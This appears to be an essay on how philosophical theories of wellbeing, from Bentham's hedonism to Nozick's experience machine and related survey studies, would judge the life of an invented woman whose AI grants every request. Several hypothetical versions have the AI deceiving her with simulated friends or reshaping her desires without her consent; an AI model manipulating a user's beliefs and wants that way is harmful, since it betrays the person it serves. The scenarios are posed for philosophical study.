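# How theories of wellbeing judge a life that AI keeps satisfied

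## The life to be judged

A person's wellbeing is what is good in itself for that person. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what it is. Some hold that it is pleasure, some that it is getting what one wants, and others that it includes things such as friendship and knowledge, whatever one feels or wants. Which view is right makes little practical difference for most people alive today, but it would make a large difference for someone whose feelings, wants and surroundings were all controlled by a very capable AI.

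In this report, the satisfied life is that of an invented person, Mara. From the age of twenty she lives with an AI that grants every request she makes, and her feelings are positive throughout. This description leaves everything else open, including whether her friends exist, where her desires come from and whether she ever does anything herself. Theories of wellbeing differ on how much those facts matter.

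### What is good for Mara

In everyday use, "wellbeing" mostly means health. The philosophical sense is wider, and Clark explains it with two comparisons in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*. Asking what wellbeing is differs from asking what causes it, just as asking what health is differs from asking whether smoking is bad for your health. Money and the AI are useful to Mara because of something further that they bring her, and a theory of wellbeing is an account of what that is.

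Clark also compares being healthy with being a saint. Mara might spend sixty pleasant years ignoring neighbours she could easily have helped. We could criticise her morally for that, but whether it also makes her life worse for her is an open question. Judging that her life is going badly also does not settle what anyone should do, including whether somebody may take the AI away. Meaning is a separate matter, since a life might be pleasant and successful for the person living it and still seem pointless to her.

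Some philosophers doubt that "good for" refers to anything. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that someone who calls pleasure "good for me" can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that she has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry responds by comparing two imaginary worlds, one containing only a Vermeer painting and the other only a person whose life is good for her. The painting may be beautiful, but its beauty is not good for the painting. Moore's analysis leaves out this difference between the two worlds, which is the one that matters for Mara.

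Wellbeing can also mean how someone is doing at a moment or how her life goes as a whole. A person can have a terrible year in a good life. Ben Bramble has argued that only the whole-life assessment makes sense, and Ben Bradley has defended the momentary one in reply. Philosophers also disagree about how the moments add up. On what Clark calls additive theories, a life's value is the sum of the goods in it minus the bads. On compositional theories the order counts too, so a life that begins in failure and ends in success is better than one with the same contents in reverse. This report is about Mara's life as a whole, though the theories often assess it through its moments.

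### Three kinds of theory, and some complaints

The usual classification of theories of wellbeing comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, a short appendix to the British philosopher Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-satisfaction theories (Parfit wrote "desire-fulfilment"), it is the one that best fulfils her desires over its whole course. On objective-list theories, some things are good for her and others bad, whatever she wants. Hedonism here is a claim about what is good for people, so a hedonist need not believe that people always pursue pleasure.

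Clark objects that Parfit's categories leave out respectable theories, such as L. W. Sumner's view that wellbeing is happiness free of fundamental error about one's own life. On Sumner's account, someone who is happy because she falsely believes that her husband adores her lacks wellbeing. This theory doesn't fit comfortably into any of Parfit's categories, yet it bears directly on an AI that deceives. Clark also complains that "objective list" has become a catch-all for every theory that is neither hedonism nor a desire theory.

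Woodard (2012) raises a deeper objection in *Classifying theories of welfare*: the map of theories conflates the question of which things are good for a person with the question of why they are good for her. Two people can agree that pleasure is good for Mara while one thinks it good because it is pleasant and the other because she wants it. If the AI deceives her, a desire theorist can call this bad for her because she does not want it. An objective-list theorist, as Parfit noted, reverses the explanation: people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. The two theorists agree about Mara as long as she minds being deceived, but they may well disagree if the AI gets her to stop minding.

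Parfit's division is a reasonable place to start if we add two kinds of theory. Informed-desire theories count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Hybrid theories require both a favourable attitude, such as enjoyment, and an object that is worthwhile or real. Parfit ended the appendix by suggesting a hybrid theory. On this view, pleasure in worthless things and knowledge without joy may each have little or no value, and what is good for someone may be to engage in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to do so.

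### Requests, desires, feelings and approval

The word "satisfied" can refer to several things. A request is what Mara says or types to the AI. A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case, and desire satisfaction happens when what she wants becomes the case, whether or not she knows it or feels anything. Felt satisfaction is the feeling of contentment. Approval is her favourable opinion of the AI itself, which she might express with a high rating.

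The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the example of someone who wants to have climbed Everest. Believing that she has climbed it does not satisfy her desire. In Parfit's example, a parent in permanent exile wants above all to have been a good parent. We can add that he feels content that he was. Unknown to him, the way he raised his children has left one unemployable and helped turn another into a petty thief, so his desire is unfulfilled even though he is content.

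The other pairs come apart in more ordinary ways:

- Request and desire: a man asks for the salad because his doctor is at the table, and wants the chips.
- Request and felt satisfaction: a novelist asks for an honest digest of her reviews, gets one and feels wretched.
- Request and approval: late at night someone asks an assistant to send a furious message to his employer. It declines, and in the morning he is grateful.
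- Desire and approval: a student who wants to learn Portuguese gives top marks to a tutor that flatters her and teaches her almost nothing.
- Felt satisfaction and approval: a woman spends a thoroughly pleasant evening on videos that a program chose for her, and resents the program.

The satisfied life is defined so that the AI grants all of Mara's requests and her feelings are good. The definition leaves open whether her desires come true and what she thinks of the AI, and neither can be inferred from her granted requests and good feelings.

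### Five versions of the same contentment

Left to herself, Mara wants to have close friends, to build wooden boats, and to understand the estuary she lives beside. Her satisfied life could take at least five forms.

In the participating version, her desires are her own and the things she desires are real. The AI finds timber, explains the tides and corrects her drawings when she asks. She cuts the planks, and she sails with people who know her.

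In the deceived version, the friends, the boats and the admiring customers are simulations, but she believes they are real. This is close to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives a person any experience they would like.

In the created-desire version, the AI gives her strong new desires that it can satisfy at once. One morning she wakes up badly wanting to see a particular pattern of coloured lights, and the AI shows it to her. The next day she wants to see a different pattern, and it shows her that one too.

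In the lowered-desire version, the AI has gradually led her to stop wanting anything that is hard to get or keep. She no longer wants friends, because friendships take years to build, or a boat, because boats leak. She wants soup and a warm room, and she has both.

In the passive version, nobody deceives Mara and her desires are her own, but the AI does everything. It builds the boats, charts the estuary and keeps up with her friends for her, and she knows this and looks on. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a whole society in a similar position, a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose needs human effort. Whether the AI satisfies Mara's desires depends on their exact content. It gives her what she wants if she wants there to be a boat, but not if she wants to build one herself, however good a boat it builds her.

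The comparison for all of these is a life Mara could have had instead. It is slightly less pleasant, and she does not get everything she asks for, but she has real friends, boats she built and knowledge of the estuary that she worked to gain.

| Life | Her desires | Friends and successes | Her own part | Requests | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating | Her own | Real | She takes part | All granted | 8 |
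| Deceived | Her own | Simulated, though she believes them real | Only inside the simulation | All granted | 8 |
| Created-desire | Strong new ones from the AI | Largely replaced by whatever the AI makes her want | Little | All granted | 8 |
| Lowered-desire | Her own, minus the costly ones | Few, and she does not miss them | Little | All granted | 8 |
| Passive | Her own | Real, but the AI's doing | None | All granted | 8 |
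| Comparison | Her own | Real | She takes part | Some refused | 7 |

Each life contains 60 adult years, from age twenty to eighty. Feelings are scored out of 10, with 0 for a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Unlike a real person's feelings, the scores stay level throughout each life, so the dispute about the order of good and bad times doesn't arise for feelings.

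The participating version is included to guard against concluding too quickly that any life in which an AI grants every request must go badly. It has nearly everything the comparison life has and is more pleasant, so anyone who draws that conclusion has to explain what is wrong with this life.

### Value lost

A life can be good and still fall short. Value lost, as the term applies here, is the shortfall of a life from the best life that was available to that person, even if the life is good in absolute terms. For any given theory of wellbeing:

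value lost = wellbeing in the best available life − wellbeing in the actual life

Mara's gladness about her life does not show that this number is zero. Parfit explains why with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He might not regret his choice, whichever he made. If an absence of regret proved that the chosen evening was the better one, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit proposes that theories based on preferences compare the preferences he would have had in each case, including how strong they were. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. So another life might have been better for someone who is always glad of the life she chose.

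Both terms in the subtraction depend on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist may disagree about how good Mara's actual life is and about which life open to her was best. The comparison life is only one of the lives open to her. If it is better than her actual life by some amount, she has lost at least that much, and more if an even better life was open to her. If it is no better, she may still have lost value, because another life open to her may have been better than her actual one.

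The standard also depends on which lives were available to the person. A farmer who died of an infected cut in 1300 had a short life, but no life with antibiotics was open to him, so their absence is not value lost in this sense. A very capable AI puts an enormous range of lives within Mara's reach, which raises the standard for her life. Her life could be better than almost anyone's today and still fall further short of what it might have been than theirs do. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) applies the same kind of standard to civilisations, calling a future "mostly great" only if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one.

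### Why the theories agree today

Very little of this disagreement shows up in practice today. The Happier Lives Institute points out that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute the agreement to the ways people can help one another. These are mostly money, education and health care, which are useful for almost any end. The friendships and knowledge that people say they want also usually make them feel better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay, gives the example of physical health, which hedonists and preference theorists both normally recommend even though neither group thinks it good in itself.

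The agreement is only rough. The Happier Lives Institute cites findings that a high income raises people's satisfaction with their lives more than their happiness from moment to moment. A hedonist will care about the momentary happiness, while a desire theorist who gives priority to what people want for their lives as a whole will care more about the overall satisfaction. The two could therefore value the same pay rise differently, though they would disagree only about how much good it does.

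Moorhouse and MacAskill call the agreement a contingent fact about the present world. It holds because each of these goods is hard to get without the others in an ordinary life. The reliable way to feel the warmth of friendship is to have friends, which takes attention, effort and some knowledge of other people. Desires are hard to change, so it is usually easier to change the world a little than to stop wanting something. An AI that controls Mara's surroundings can supply the warmth without the friends. If it also controls her mind, it can install or remove desires, so it no longer needs to change the world.

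Taken far enough, this makes the theories' ideal lives diverge. Forethought's essay describes a life optimised ever harder for pleasure until it becomes undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which gives a desire theorist very little to count. Moorhouse and MacAskill add the opposite possibility of beings whose every preference is satisfied but who feel almost nothing good. Mara's case is milder than either. Her feelings stay at 8 in all five versions, so anyone who ranks one version above another must be counting something besides how she feels.

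## Hedonism

Hedonists hold that a person's wellbeing depends only on the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience in their life. According to Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), two beings who felt exactly the same pleasures and pains cannot differ in how well their lives went for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) includes all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment under pleasure, so Mara's absorption in a tide table counts. "Pain" covers everything that feels bad, including mild boredom.

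According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full hedonist answers both of the questions that Woodard separated. On this view, only pleasure is good for us and only pain is bad, and pleasure is good because it is pleasant.

Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the best-known hedonists, argued that pleasure is the only good because it is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake. As the encyclopedia article *Hedonism* points out, this argument also needs the premise that only what a person wants for its own sake is good for her, which is a desire theory rather than a hedonist one. The difference between the two theories matters if an AI can change what Mara wants. Suppose it gives her a strong desire to be famous after her death. A full hedonist ignores the new desire, while someone who thinks pleasure is good only because people want it must now count fame as good for her too.

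### Adding up Mara's pleasure

Bentham set out the classic way of measuring pleasure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He was advising legislators, who have to choose between acts before they know the results, so his list includes how certain a pleasure is and how soon it will come. It also includes the chance that more pleasures, or pains, will follow, though he noted that this is strictly a property of the act. For a whole life, two items remain: how intense each pleasure is and how long it lasts. Bentham told his legislators to add up the pleasures on one side and the pains on the other and take the balance. He did not spell out in that chapter how intensity and duration combine, but the usual textbook rule, which appears in teaching notes from Lander University, is to multiply them:

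wellbeing = sum of (intensity × duration) over all the experiences in a life, with unpleasant ones counting as negative

Each of the five versions of Mara's life contains 60 adult years at 8, for a total of 8 × 60 = 480. The comparison life totals 7 × 60 = 420. So on simple hedonism the five versions are equally good, with no extra value for the participating version being real, and each is better than the comparison life by 60.

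Multiplying like this assumes a true zero and equal steps between the scores. Roger Crisp, in a 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, suggested a possible unit, a minute of some experience that the person prefers, with a given strength, to having no experience. Nobody can measure lives that precisely. But Mara's lives are equally long and the feeling in each stays constant, so a hedonist can rank them knowing only that 8 is more than 7. The exact figures matter when lives differ in length, or when good times must make up for bad ones.

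### How a hedonist finds value lost

A hedonist need not approve of every satisfied life, because the definition requires only that Mara's feelings are positive, and they can be only barely positive. If she spent all 60 years at 1, mildly content and never unhappy, with every request granted, her life would score 60. The comparison life would be seven times as good, even with its refusals and leaks.

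Even at 8, she may have lost a great deal. Suppose the AI could have kept her at 10. The best available life would then score 600, and she would have lost 600 − 480 = 120. Suppose it could also have doubled her adult years to 120. The best available life would then score 1,200, and she would have lost 720, which is more than the 480 her actual life scored. The loss is the same in all five versions if the same lives were open to her in each.

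An AI that grants every request can still leave Mara far short of the pleasure she could have had, partly because she can ask only for what occurs to her. Someone who has never felt a 10 may not know that there is more to ask for. Mara might also ask the AI never to interfere with her brain, and a hedonist would say that granting this request would deprive her of the 120. Asking for as much pleasure as possible might not work either, at least for a person with an ordinary mind. Mill and other hedonists have long observed that some people enjoy their lives most when they are aiming at something else. An AI that understood this about Mara might give her a plank and a saw. A hedonist would approve, but only because she would enjoy using them.

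### What the 8 measures

All this assumes that we know what pleasure is. The simplest idea is that it is one particular sensation, which sunshine, jokes and solved problems all cause. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert*, replied that there is no such sensation, so if it were the only good thing, nothing good would ever have happened. He later gave the example that the warm, drowsy pleasure of lying on a beach does not feel like the cold, bracing pleasure of a beer on a hot day.

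There are two main ways to respond. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, defends the view that enjoyable experiences do share a "feeling tone". In his book *Reasons and the Good* he compares enjoyment with colour. Red and blue are both colours although they have no common ingredient, and the experiences of the beach and the beer are likewise enjoyable in two specific ways. The other response locates pleasure in an attitude. On Feldman's attitudinal hedonism, the beach and the beer have in common that the person enjoys them, and enjoying is an attitude she takes towards the experience, as she might be pleased about a piece of news. Crisp had defended an attitude account in his 2003 draft, on which a pleasure is an experience that someone wants, because of how it feels, while she is having it.

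Heathwood, reviewing *Reasons and the Good*, describes a professional wine taster who has stopped enjoying the wine by the hundredth sip but can still classify it correctly. The taste is apparently the same and only her liking for it has gone, which suggests that the pleasure was never part of the taste. But Heathwood grants that a tack in a bare foot seems painful by its very nature, whatever our attitude to it. Bramble thinks we want pleasant feelings because they feel good, and that attitude accounts reverse this explanation.

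Mara's score is 480 whichever account of pleasure we choose, because we stipulated that the 8 is an amount of pleasure. But the choice changes what the AI has to do to reach that score. On an attitude account, it could leave the taste of the soup unchanged and make her like it more. Bramble objects that a neutral sensation would then become a benefit merely because she had come to want it, even though nothing felt different. On the feeling-tone account, liking the soup more doesn't benefit her unless eating it also feels better.

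How the score of 8 is measured also matters. Bramble, who sides with the feeling accounts, draws on work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Daniel Haybron on how badly people judge their own experience. In Haybron's example, someone has lived so long with a whining refrigerator that he no longer notices it. When the compressor stops, he discovers that he has a headache and that the noise had been spoiling his days. If that is possible, Mara could sincerely report an 8 while feeling a 6. An AI that relied on her reports would then, without either of them detecting it, give her a life worth 360, which is worse than the comparison life.

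### The argument for hedonism

Why believe a theory on which Mara's simulated friends are as good for her as real ones? The main argument has three premises:

1. Pleasure is good for us and pain is bad for us.
2. Something can benefit or harm us only if it affects our experience.
3. If that is so, it is because benefits and harms consist of pleasures and pains.

The first premise is about as uncontroversial as anything in ethics, and the best objection to it concerns pleasure in cruelty. The serial killer Ted Bundy enjoyed his victims' pain, and many people feel that his enjoyment made things worse. A hedonist can agree that Bundy's pleasure was monstrous and still hold that it was good for him. This would help to explain why such cases are so offensive, since he did something horrible and gained from it. That seems right to me as an account of wellbeing rather than morality, and Mara's pleasures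 have no victims anyway.

Philosophers call the second premise the experience requirement. Some people find it obvious that an event which makes no difference to Mara's experience cannot affect her in the way a harm must. For those who don't, Bramble argues that fame and success cannot benefit us without affecting our experience. If they could, they could also benefit us after we were dead, and nothing can do that. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson wanted their work to be appreciated, and it became enormously successful after they died, yet we still think of their lives as unfortunate.

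The van Gogh example doesn't prove as much as Bramble needs. Recognition might have made van Gogh's life somewhat better without coming close to making up for years of illness, loneliness and despair. Bramble concedes the argument is not decisive. He says his opponents would need a principled reason why benefits after death are always slight, but they need only say that the misery in these cases was greater than the benefit. There are also counterexamples that don't involve death. Parfit's exiled parent is alive and content while his children's lives go wrong because of how he raised them. If that makes his own life worse, as many people believe, the second premise is false.

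The third premise gets less attention and may be the weakest. Bramble assumes that if benefits consist in changes to experience, they consist in pleasures and pains. But Richard Kraut and Uriah Kriegel accept the experience requirement and reject hedonism, because they think a conscious state can be valuable for reasons other than its pleasantness. Suppose Mara suddenly grasps why the spring tides come a day or two after the new moon. On a view like theirs, the experience of understanding could be good for her apart from the pleasure she takes in it. The participating version could then be better than the lowered-desire version even though both feel like an 8. The deceived version might well be as good as the participating one, because a good enough simulation could give her the same experience of understanding.

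Hedonists also defend their view by imagining a life without pleasure. Crisp describes a woman, R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and lives virtuously, but enjoys none of it. He doubts that her life is of any value to her. This is a good reason to think that wellbeing requires enjoyment, but not that enjoyment is enough. A hybrid theorist, who thinks wellbeing requires enjoying something worthwhile, can agree with Crisp about R.

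### The oyster

If only intensity and duration count, enough of a feeble pleasure will outweigh any amount of a great one. In a now-standard example from Crisp, you are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you two. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who is cheerful, successful and honoured and dies at seventy-seven, or an oyster whose whole life feels like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like. If each year of Haydn's life scores a generous 8 for pleasure, his total is 616. An oyster scoring 0.1 a year passes that after 6,160 years. Many people say they would still choose Haydn, however long the oyster lived.

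Some hedonists accept the result. J. M. E. McTaggart, who was not a hedonist, also accepted it when he described a similar life early in the twentieth century. The article *Hedonism* adds that other theories face the same problem. Any plausible theory gives some value to simple bodily pleasure, and if those small amounts keep adding up, the value of a long enough oyster life will exceed whatever value friendships and symphonies contribute. The oyster case is therefore at least as much an objection to unlimited adding as to hedonism.

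Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. Bentham had held that, prejudice aside, the children's game of push-pin was as valuable as music and poetry. To decide which of two pleasures is higher, Mill proposed asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, that one is higher. He expected them to prefer the pleasures of intellect, feeling and imagination.

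Mill's judges would not accept any quantity of the lower pleasure in place of the higher one, so we cannot represent his view by multiplying Mara's 8 by a bonus for quality. Higher pleasures come first. If soup and warmth are lower pleasures and understanding the estuary is a higher one, the comparison life at 420 ranks above the lowered-desire life at 480, even if the soup lasted for a million years. The created-desire version, with its coloured lights, probably ranks below the comparison life too. But the deceived version still ranks equal to the participating one if the simulation gives Mara the same pleasures of friendship and discovery, because Mill is still ranking pleasures.

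Critics complain that Mill can keep his ranking of pleasures only by giving up hedonism. Either the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, which makes the ranking one of quantity, or they are better for some other reason, such as being noble, and then something besides pleasantness makes them good. Crisp once suggested that nobility might make a pleasure more pleasant, but he came to think this unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain why nobility, if it can do that, isn't good for us in its own right.

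Crisp's later answer is that Haydn's life contains more enjoyment than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. Someone who has just drunk a glass of cold lemonade and finished *Pride and Prejudice* might say that she could never enjoy the lemonade as much as the novel, however long the lemonade lasted. Heathwood finds this close to inconceivable. Enjoyment is a psychological quantity, and on Crisp's view all the great meals and massages anyone has ever had gave less of it in total than Heathwood will get the next time somebody quotes Mark Twain. He thinks the reader of Austen must mean that the novel was better or mattered more to her, and I think he is right.

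Crisp's answer would not distinguish between the versions of Mara's life, because each already has an 8 for enjoyment. If he is right, a life of soup could never have reached 8. His 2003 draft considers a case closer to hers, in which the angel offers to alter your desires so that, as an oyster, you will very strongly want the experiences you are having. On the attitude account he then held, stronger desire means more enjoyment, and he accepted that the hedonist must call this the better life. The AI in the lowered-desire version makes much the same change to Mara's desires, but without asking her.

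### Pleasures that repeat

Heathwood also notes that the oyster's life has two separate faults. Its pleasures are low, and they are always the same. Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures addresses only the first fault, because a life of higher pleasure can also be monotonous. Somebody could spend thousands of years enjoying one mathematical proof, or one witty line of Jane Austen.

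Bramble holds that a pleasure which merely repeats an earlier one, with nothing new in how it feels, adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes. He judges a life by which kinds of pleasure a person has felt and the highest degree to which she felt each. He adds that many apparent repeats are slightly new, as when the same coffee tastes different in new company. True repeats can still be useful, because they refresh us and keep us going until something new comes along.

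Suppose that in her lowered-desire life Mara feels only three kinds of pleasure, from soup, warmth and sleep, and each of them reaches 8. Suppose that the comparison life includes 40 kinds, each reaching 7. Bramble gives no rule for totals, but for illustration we can count each kind once, at its highest degree:

| | Lowered-desire life | Comparison life |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's measure | 8 × 60 = 480 | 7 × 60 = 420 |
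| Each kind of pleasure counted once | 3 × 8 = 24 | 40 × 7 = 280 |

The ranking reverses. Mara could easily have felt all three pleasures at full strength by the end of her first week. If she did, the nearly 22,000 days of contentment that followed add nothing to her life in themselves, and dying at twenty-one would have been no worse for her as far as pleasure goes.

How much pleasure contributes to Mara's wellbeing in the created-desire version, where the AI shows her a different pattern of lights every day, depends on what counts as a new kind of pleasure. Bramble would probably say that the patterns are new sources of the same old pleasure, as he does when Heathwood suggests giving a man who lives for sex with pigs some new pigs and new farms. On that reading the lights contribute a single 8. If each pattern gives its own kind of pleasure, they contribute about 175,000. Bramble gives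 plausible reasons why friends and novels offer more variety than bodily pleasures do, but no way of counting kinds that would settle a case like this. The variety also doesn't have to come from real things. A good simulation could supply much of it, though Bramble doubts that fake friends could give anyone the full range of the pleasures of love. This doubt is central to his reply to Nozick's experience machine.

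*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) raises the more basic problem of what Bramble should say about pain. His formula treats pain like pleasure, so pains that only repeat earlier ones don't count either. Suppose two sisters have each felt the same intense pleasure and the same intense pain. One then feels that pleasure for ever, and the other feels that pain for ever. Neither feels anything new, so his formula implies that their lives are equally good, which is very hard to believe. If Bramble says instead that repeated pains do count, he has to explain why they make a life worse when repeated pleasures can't make it better.

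Ordinary hedonists have a simpler explanation of why monotony is bad: people get bored, and their pleasure fades. That is probably enough for most of us, but the AI can prevent boredom, and by stipulation Mara's feelings never drop below 8. The explanation therefore gives a hedonist no reason to rate her life lower. The hedonist can either accept Bramble's principle, including what it implies about the two sisters, or accept that sixty years of soup are worth 480.

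## The experience machine thought experiment

Hedonists give Mara's deceived life and her participating life the same score, 480, although in the deceived life she only believes she has friends. The best-known objection to hedonism uses a thought experiment about this difference. If the objection works, it also defeats views like Kraut's and Kriegel's, which count conscious states besides pleasure.

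### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a short section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head, unaware that you were there, and think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, you would come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside and look after them. When Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, he made the choice last for the rest of your life and put friendly aliens in charge of the equipment.

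Robert Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the machine, and in 1974 he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. Finally, the machine limits us to a reality no deeper than what people can construct.

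Nozick then imagined other machines that would address our reasons for refusing the first. If we refuse because we care what we are like, a transformation machine could first make us as brave and witty as we wished. He was sure that nobody would use it and then enter the experience machine. If we refuse because we want to make a difference to the world, a "result machine" could produce whatever results we would have produced ourselves. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines.

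In 1989 Nozick added a case that doesn't involve a machine. An artist is happy and proud of his work, but the critics and friends who praise it snicker behind his back, his partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few of us would wish such a life on our own children, however pleasant it felt. Nozick thought the artist wants to be loved and admired, and enjoys his life only because he thinks he is. Nozick also said explicitly that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. His view therefore differs from a desire theory, despite the resemblance, because a desire theory says the artist is badly off because he doesn't get what he wants.

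### From refusing the machine to being worse off inside it

As an argument against hedonism, the original case runs like this:

1. If hedonism is true, the more pleasant of two lives is better for the person who lives it.
2. A life in the machine would be more pleasant than a life outside it.
3. So if hedonism is true, a life in the machine would be better for her.
4. A life in the machine would not be better for her.
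5. So hedonism is false.

Hedonism implies the first premise and the story stipulates the second, so the argument depends on premise 4. The evidence for it is that readers say they would not plug in. But people sometimes turn down things that would be good for them. A nurse who refuses a happier job abroad because her father is dying need not think the job would have been bad for her. Readers' refusal to plug in shows that the life inside would be worse for them only if they refuse because they think it would be worse for them, and they are right to think so.

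Nozick did not supply this premise in 1974. He asked what matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside, and people care about many things besides their own wellbeing. His immediate conclusion was about animals rather than human wellbeing. He warned against assuming that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them.

Counting refusals can't prove the further premise either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about it is mistaken. According to the article, the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Many people value reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it is valuable for its own sake. That inference fails if something else explains the refusals better, and since 2010 several philosophers have run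 experiments to test whether something does.

### What people choose

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as worrying that the machine wouldn't work properly. Others cited responsibilities to other people. Weijers also discounted the answers of students who found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

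Felipe De Brigard had already turned the story round in 2010. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put versions of this to 72 American undergraduates, about 24 for each version:

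- One group learned nothing about their life outside, and 54% of them wanted to leave the machine.
- Another group heard that outside they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half of them wanted to leave.
- The remaining group heard that outside they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, and only three of the 24 wanted to leave.

The Internet Encyclopedia quotes only the last figure, about 13%, as the share of people who choose reality once they are inside the machine. But that figure is better evidence of how people feel about prison than of how much they value reality.

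De Brigard's reversal has its own flaw, because the machine is now the familiar option. Weijers therefore asked about 80 students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had been in the machine. The students had to ignore the effects on everyone else, assume the machine worked perfectly, and say what was best for Boris. About 55% chose the machine. This question is also closer to premise 4 than Nozick's, since it asks what would be good for someone rather than what the reader would do.

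In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the tank with a pill. Of their participants, 29% would enter the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved how well they functioned. Someone who has taken the pleasure pill still sees her own kitchen and talks to her own sister, and only her feelings about them have changed. The experiment therefore shows that people mind inappropriate feelings less than they mind losing touch with the world, rather than that they mainly dislike tanks and electrodes.

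Professional philosophers give much the same answer as Weijers's students. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 77% said, or leaned towards saying, that they would not enter the machine, and about 13% that they would. This is again a question about what someone would do, so the answers don't settle the further premise. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers answered different versions of the story inconsistently, and were only slightly more consistent than other people. Training also does not seem to stop them from misreading the story. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored part of the story or added something to it. One philosopher, for example, stayed out because a girlfriend would be sad.

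Most of these participants were students or online workers in English-speaking countries. Kelly Inglis ran a related study at a Chinese university in 2021, but she asked about a different machine, which produces a constant heroin-like high with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of her participants thought it would be a good future if every sentient being were attached to one. This result doesn't show whether the same people would refuse a machine that offered them novels and friends.

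### How much status quo bias explains

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists have used results like De Brigard's to deny that people share any general intuition against the machine. De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On this account, people outside the machine stay out and people inside stay in because both prefer the life they know. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this explanation and adds risk aversion to it.

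In an earlier run of the Boris experiment, 60% of students who read that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine recommended it, compared with 48% of those who read only that he had been offered a permanent place. This 12-point difference is only just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the 39-point gap between the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine and the 55% who recommended one to Boris in the later run, so part of that gap must come from the other changes, such as choosing for a stranger and ruling out practical worries.

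The bias also fails to explain one of De Brigard's own results. The students who were told nothing about life outside were asked to imagine that they had never known anything but the machine, and nobody promised them that reality would be more pleasant. If they cared only about pleasure and familiarity, they should have chosen to stay, but 13 of the 24 (54%) chose to leave. With so few people, the percentage among students in general could easily be 20 points higher or lower. But even if only a third would leave, many people would be willing to give up everything they know for the sake of reality, or perhaps out of curiosity.

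Reluctance to switch lives may not be a bias. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who don't want to switch are holding on to particular people and places, which is rational. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested the idea on American online workers. Of 140 people who considered a very enjoyable machine with no other real people in it, 42% thought they should accept. A second group of 101 also read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of them would accept. Weijers concludes that relationships matter to people more than reality does. But a world that all your friends have left is also less pleasant to live in, so a hedonist would also predict some of this change.

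Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, has a simpler explanation of the results. Many people think reality and pleasure are both good for us, and that enough extra pleasure makes up for losing reality. Someone who thinks this will tell Boris to enter a machine vastly more enjoyable than his real life, even though their view contradicts hedonism. Rowland tested this by rewriting the story so that Boris's two possible lives were equally long and equally happy. Of 81 online workers, 73 said he should choose the real one. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

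| Study | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| De Brigard, about 24 students | Already inside, no information about life outside | 46% |
| De Brigard, about 24 students | Already inside, a rich artist outside | 50% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Already inside, a prisoner outside | 87% |
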